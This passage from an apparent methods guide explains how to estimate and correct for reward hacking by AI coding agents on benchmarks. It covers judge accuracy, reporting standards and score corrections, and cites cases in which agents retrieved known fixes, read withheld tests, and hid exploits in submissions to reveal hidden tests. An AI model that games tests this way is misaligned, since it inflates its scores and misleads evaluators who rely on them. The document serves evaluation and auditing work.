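Reusing one set of labels is tempting when an audit covers several models, but it assumes that the judge is equally good on all of them. Suppose model A is the one in the main example, with a true rate of 15%. Model B's true rate is 20%, but its hacks are subtler, and the judge's sensitivity on them is only 40%. The judge flags 8.9% of B's passes. Correcting that figure with labels from model A gives:

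| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 15% | 20% |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from A | 15% | 11% |
| Prediction-powered, labels from A | 15% | 12% |

Both methods make B look better than A when it is actually worse. Reading more runs from A wouldn't reveal the problem.

Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports such a reversal in real data, although the judges were marking exam answers, not looking for hacks. Fiedler measured judge quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. With shared labels, the estimated difference between the two models was clearly negative when the true difference was positive.

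J is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a J of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference between models. A small audit may be too imprecise to detect a difference, so an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing labels is safe.

Auditing each model separately is safer. Splitting the 200 readings equally between A and B would widen A's margin from 3.3 to about 4.5 points, but it would reveal the judge's low sensitivity on B.

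This matters for Luo and colleagues' comparisons between models, because they don't break down their 39 validation runs by model. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the pipeline found violations in 71 of 104 passed tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. A weaker judge is unlikely to explain so large a drop, since its sensitivity would have had to fall almost to zero. Most of the violations that disappeared also involved copying from the repository's history, which the pre-scan searches for by rule. Luo and colleagues say that changes in what the agents could access may have contributed to the drop. Smaller differences are less certain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the pipeline found violations in 1 of 67 tasks (1.5%) for Opus 4.8 and in 3 of the same 67 (4.5%) for Opus 5, so a single misjudged run would change the comparison.

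### Tuning the judge on the audit's labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge is independent of the labelled runs. An auditor breaks this assumption by rewriting the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 human labels. The judge will then make fewer mistakes on those runs than on the other 2,800, and the correction will usually be too small. GSO's developers refined their detector on the same detections they checked, so those checks are not an independent test of its accuracy.

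The simplest solution is to tune the prompt on one set of labelled runs and keep another for the estimate, but this leaves fewer labels for each purpose. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe an alternative for models trained on the labelled data. Their method divides the labels into several parts, trains a model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. They found that this makes better use of the labels than a single split.

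### Errors that people and the judge share

All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. The prediction-powered method therefore estimates the rate the reviewers would have reported if they had read all 3,000 runs. Suppose 10 more of the 200 audited runs contain subtle hacks that both the judge and the reviewers missed. The true rate would then be about 20%, but these runs don't show up as disagreements, so the estimate would stay at 15% and the upper end of its interval at 18.3%. Planted runs can reveal such errors if the auditor uses them to test the reviewers as well as the judge.

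Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may defer to it. If they had accepted the judge's decision on 4 of the 8 runs it missed, the correction would have been (4 − 2)/200 = 1 point, and the estimate would have been 13% instead of 15%. The judge would also have looked more accurate, with 6 errors instead of 10.

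## Reporting the rate and correcting the benchmark score

Readers usually get an audit's result as a single percentage, often next to the benchmark score it corrects. They can interpret that percentage only if they know how the auditor arrived at it.

### What to report

The table lists what an auditor should publish. The example uses the first section's 1,000 runs, of which 600 passed.

| Item | Example |
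|---|---|
| Rules | Hard-coded outputs, copied fixes and incomplete fixes are illegitimate; a hack that had no effect is not |
| Denominator | 600 passing runs out of 1,000 scheduled, on 200 tasks |
| Sampling | A simple random sample of the 600, with no runs excluded |
| Number read | 200 runs: 16 illegitimate, 184 legitimate, none undecided |
| Readers | Two programmers working independently; a third settled disagreements |
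| Agreement | Both flagged 12 runs, only A flagged 4, only B flagged 3, neither flagged 181 |
| Interval | 8%, with a 95% interval of 5.4% to 11.6% |
| Estimated misses | The readers caught 16 of 20 planted hacks, so the corrected rate is 8% / 0.80 = 10%, with an interval of 6.5% to 15.9% |
| Setup | Agents could use the internet and read the repository's history |

The interval for the 8% is a Wilson interval with the finite population correction, because the reviewers read a third of the passes. The interval for the 10% is wider because the reviewers' sensitivity, estimated from 20 planted hacks, could be anywhere between 58% and 92%.

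The setup belongs in the report because it affects how often agents hack. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-agent company Cursor, Jain reports that agents tried to hack more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Jain's team had also used outdated copies of some tasks, with the official fixes still in the repository history.

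Readers should also know who could change or block the report. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If the auditor changes individual results, each change needs a reason that others can check. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers recorded the rule and evidence behind every correction, and the researchers kept both the original and corrected scores.

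### Why published rates don't compare

Published rates of cheating range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because the audits counted different things. Two other recent audits also measured different things. *TensorBench* (2026) had two model judges look for weakened tests, empty patches and similar signs in 1,393 coding runs. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use outside tools, compared automatic verdicts with human ones.

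| Source and model | Rate | What counts | Unit | Denominator | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | Any hack, even a failed one | Run | All runs | A model flags, people check |
| CAISI: o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% (5 of 498) | Passes that overfit the tests | Task, one run each | All tasks | A model flags, people check |
| Jain: Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | 63% | Passes that retrieved the known fix | Run | Passing runs | A model |
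| Luo and colleagues: Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro | 73.5% (36 of 49) | Violations | Task | Tasks that Opus 4.7 also passed | Model judges, with 39 runs checked by people across the whole study |
| *TensorBench*: five of seven agents | At most 1.5% | Four suspicious patterns in tests and patches | Run | Runs with a settled label, passed or failed | Two models |
| *DynamicMCPBench*: one model | 5.1% (26 of 514) | Passes that a person rejects for any reason | Annotated result | Automatic passes | A person |

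Some of these figures can be converted from shares of passes to shares of all runs. Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of its SWE-bench Pro runs, so if 63% of those passes retrieved the fix, about 55% of all runs both passed and retrieved it. Jain also reports that the agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all 731 runs and in the repository's history in 9%. These shares include failed runs, so their sum can't be compared with the 63%.

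Converting CAISI's figure into a share of passes requires the number of tasks that o4-mini passed. If o4-mini passed half of the 498 tasks, the 5 cases would be 2% of its passes. METR's 0.7% is even harder to convert, because it includes failed hacks and comes from an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released.

The rates would differ even with the same denominator, because the audits had different rules for which passes to count as illegitimate. Jain's auditor looked only for retrieved answers and would not count a hard-coded price table. The annotator for *DynamicMCPBench* could reject a pass for an honest mistake.

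### Multiplying the score by the legitimate share

The first section removed the illegitimate share of passes from the example's score. As a formula:

corrected score = pass rate × (1 − false-pass rate)

The example audit again gives 54%, and the limits of the false-pass rate give the limits of the score:

Lower limit: 60% × (1 − 0.159) = 50.5%

Upper limit: 60% × (1 − 0.065) = 56.1%

This interval describes the 1,000 runs the team collected. For future runs of the same kind, the auditor has to drop the finite population correction and add the sampling error of the pass rate, which widens the interval to about 49% to 58% if the runs are independent. The interval would be even wider with several runs per task.

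*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a much larger correction. A defective grader had passed 4,073 of 4,320 runs by four agents, a score of 94.3%. Under the corrected labels, 1,244 of those passes became failures, a false-pass rate of 1,244/4,073 = 30.5%. The corrected score is 94.3% × 0.695 = 65.5%. These false passes came from the grader's defect rather than from hacking by the agents, but the arithmetic is the same.

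The correction also changed the agents' ranking, because the defect had helped some of them more than others. An auditor who applied the overall 30.5% to each agent would have missed the change, since multiplying every score by the same number can't alter their order. Comparing agents therefore requires a separate false-pass rate for each one.

The formula leaves the failed runs alone, so it can only lower a score. In the human check of *DynamicMCPBench*, the automatic scorer had passed 514 of 975 annotated results, or 52.7%. The annotator rejected 26 of those passes, which lowers the score to 50.1%. But the annotator would also have passed 230 of the 461 results that the scorer had failed:

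52.7% × (1 − 0.051) + 47.3% × 0.499 = 73.6%

Auditing only the passes would have moved this score in the wrong direction, by less than 3 points. Audits that read only failures have the reverse problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, and notes that this sample can't show how many passes are false. The WebArena-Lite reviewers also checked only failures for wrong verdicts, so their corrections could only raise scores.

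### What the agent would score without the shortcut

Applying the formula to Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro gives 87.1% × (1 − 0.63) = 32%. Jain's team then reran the benchmark with the repository's history removed and internet access blocked, except for a list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 Max scored 73.0%.

Mistakes by Cursor's auditor are unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the corrected score were 73%, only 16% of the original passes would be illegitimate, and the auditor would have wrongly flagged more than half of the legitimate ones. The auditor didn't know which runs had passed, but Jain doesn't report any human check of its labels, so the 63% could still be wrong by a smaller amount.

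The gap probably exists mainly because the agent could solve many of these tasks but looked up the answer when it was available. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score. If the tasks it had solved honestly stayed solved and those it had failed stayed failed, the agent solved about three-quarters of the tasks behind those points (about 41 of the 55) without the leaks.

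The 32% is an estimate of how often the agent did the task by permitted means when a shortcut was available, and the 73% is an estimate of how often it can pass when that shortcut is removed. The 73% is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to fix new bugs, because no fix for them exists online. If a company needs to know whether the agent will follow rules when nobody enforces them, the 32% is more useful.

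The rerun isn't a perfect measure of ability either. Blocking the internet also prevents the agent from reading documentation, which could make its score lower than it would be in normal work. On the other hand, the agent may remember some fixes from training, and changing the environment can't remove that knowledge.

Agents may also find another leak. Luo and colleagues blocked access to the official fix in one task's repository history and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of a withheld test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore audit passes from a rerun by the same rules as the original passes. Jain reports only the rerun's scores.

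An agent that passes illegitimately can't always do the task legitimately. In another of Luo and colleagues' cases, agents had to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot, and three AI models downloaded an existing description of the robot. Luo and colleagues then blocked network access and gave each AI model three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, and the other two never passed.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells coding agents and promotes its private benchmark, CursorBench, as less vulnerable to leaks. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop Jain reports, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, the model fell from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and effort setting.

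### Counting cheating runs as failures, successes or missing data

METR faced the same choice when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

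METR collects six runs of each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then several reviewers check those runs and change scores where necessary. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

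The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs. For example, suppose an agent has 6 honest passes, 6 passes by cheating and 8 honest failures on tasks that take a person about ten hours.

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6/20 = 30% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | Without cheating, the agent would have failed every time |
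| Missing data | 6/14 = 43% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Without cheating, it would have passed as often as in its other runs on similar tasks |
| Successes | 12/20 = 60% | Over 270 hours | Without cheating, it would have passed every time |

In the example, the success rate at ten hours is above 50% only if cheating counts as success, so the time horizon is longer than ten hours only in that case.

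METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which has the same effect as the score correction. This probably underestimates the model's ability, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, as Opus 4.8 Max apparently did on most of its retrieved fixes. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates the model's ability.

Dropping the runs in which the agent cheated removes a selected group. If agents cheat mostly when honest work is going badly, the remaining runs make the model look better than it is. Dropping runs can also leave a task with no data if the agent cheated in all six. METR lost the data for several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain the interval's upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

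METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published all three to show how much the result depends on the treatment. METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update uses much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

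### When a model stops hacking

The false-pass rate can fall partly because the model no longer passes some tasks. Luo and colleagues measured this effect on SWE-bench Pro with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 had violations in 36 of 49 tasks (73.5%). Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of those 49 tasks and had violations in 4 of the 36 (11.1%). Fable 5 had violations in 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed, and in 24 of the 36 tasks that both models passed (66.7%).

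The fair comparison is therefore between 66.7% for Fable 5 (95% interval 50% to 80%) and 11.1% for Fable 5.1 (4% to 25%). The intervals do not overlap, and selection accounts for only about 7 points of the original 62-point difference.

Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any passing attempt on it contains one, which makes models with more attempts look worse. Suppose every attempt passes and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a violation. The chance that a task counts as a violation is then 10% with one attempt and 27% with three. Both Fable models had one attempt per task. The older Opus 4.7 had three and had violations in only 24.5% of the 49 tasks, so this rule can't explain the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.

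Correcting the scores shows how much illegitimate passes can affect a leaderboard. The next table includes every task each model attempted, with one attempt per task, and counts both violations and other unearned passes as illegitimate. The corrected scores are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Passed | Illegitimate | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 52 of 70 | 39 | 74.3% | 18.6% |
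| Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 | 4 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 | 31 | 100% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 | 73 | 100% | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 | 4 | 92.3% | 88.5% |

Correcting the scores reverses the ranking, putting Fable 5.1 ahead of Fable 5. With only 70 tasks, the Wilson intervals for the corrected scores are 11% to 29% for Fable 5 and 35% to 57% for Fable 5.1. The corrected scores don't establish that Fable 5.1 is better at programming, because Fable 5 might have solved many of the 39 tasks it passed illegitimately if the leaks had been closed. Settling that would require rerunning both models in a sealed environment.

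The OpenAI rows need more caution. Two models passed all 104 tasks, which suggests that the set consists of tasks they were already known to pass. If so, their original scores are poor estimates of their performance on the whole benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra is at a disadvantage because the tasks were not selected from those it had passed. The differences in access mentioned earlier may also affect the comparison.

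The judges found no violations in GPT-6 Astra's 96 passed tasks, but the Wilson interval for the violation rate extends to 3.9%. They still labelled 4 of these passes unearned, so the false-pass rate under this audit's definition is 4.2%, with an interval of 1.6% to 10.2%.
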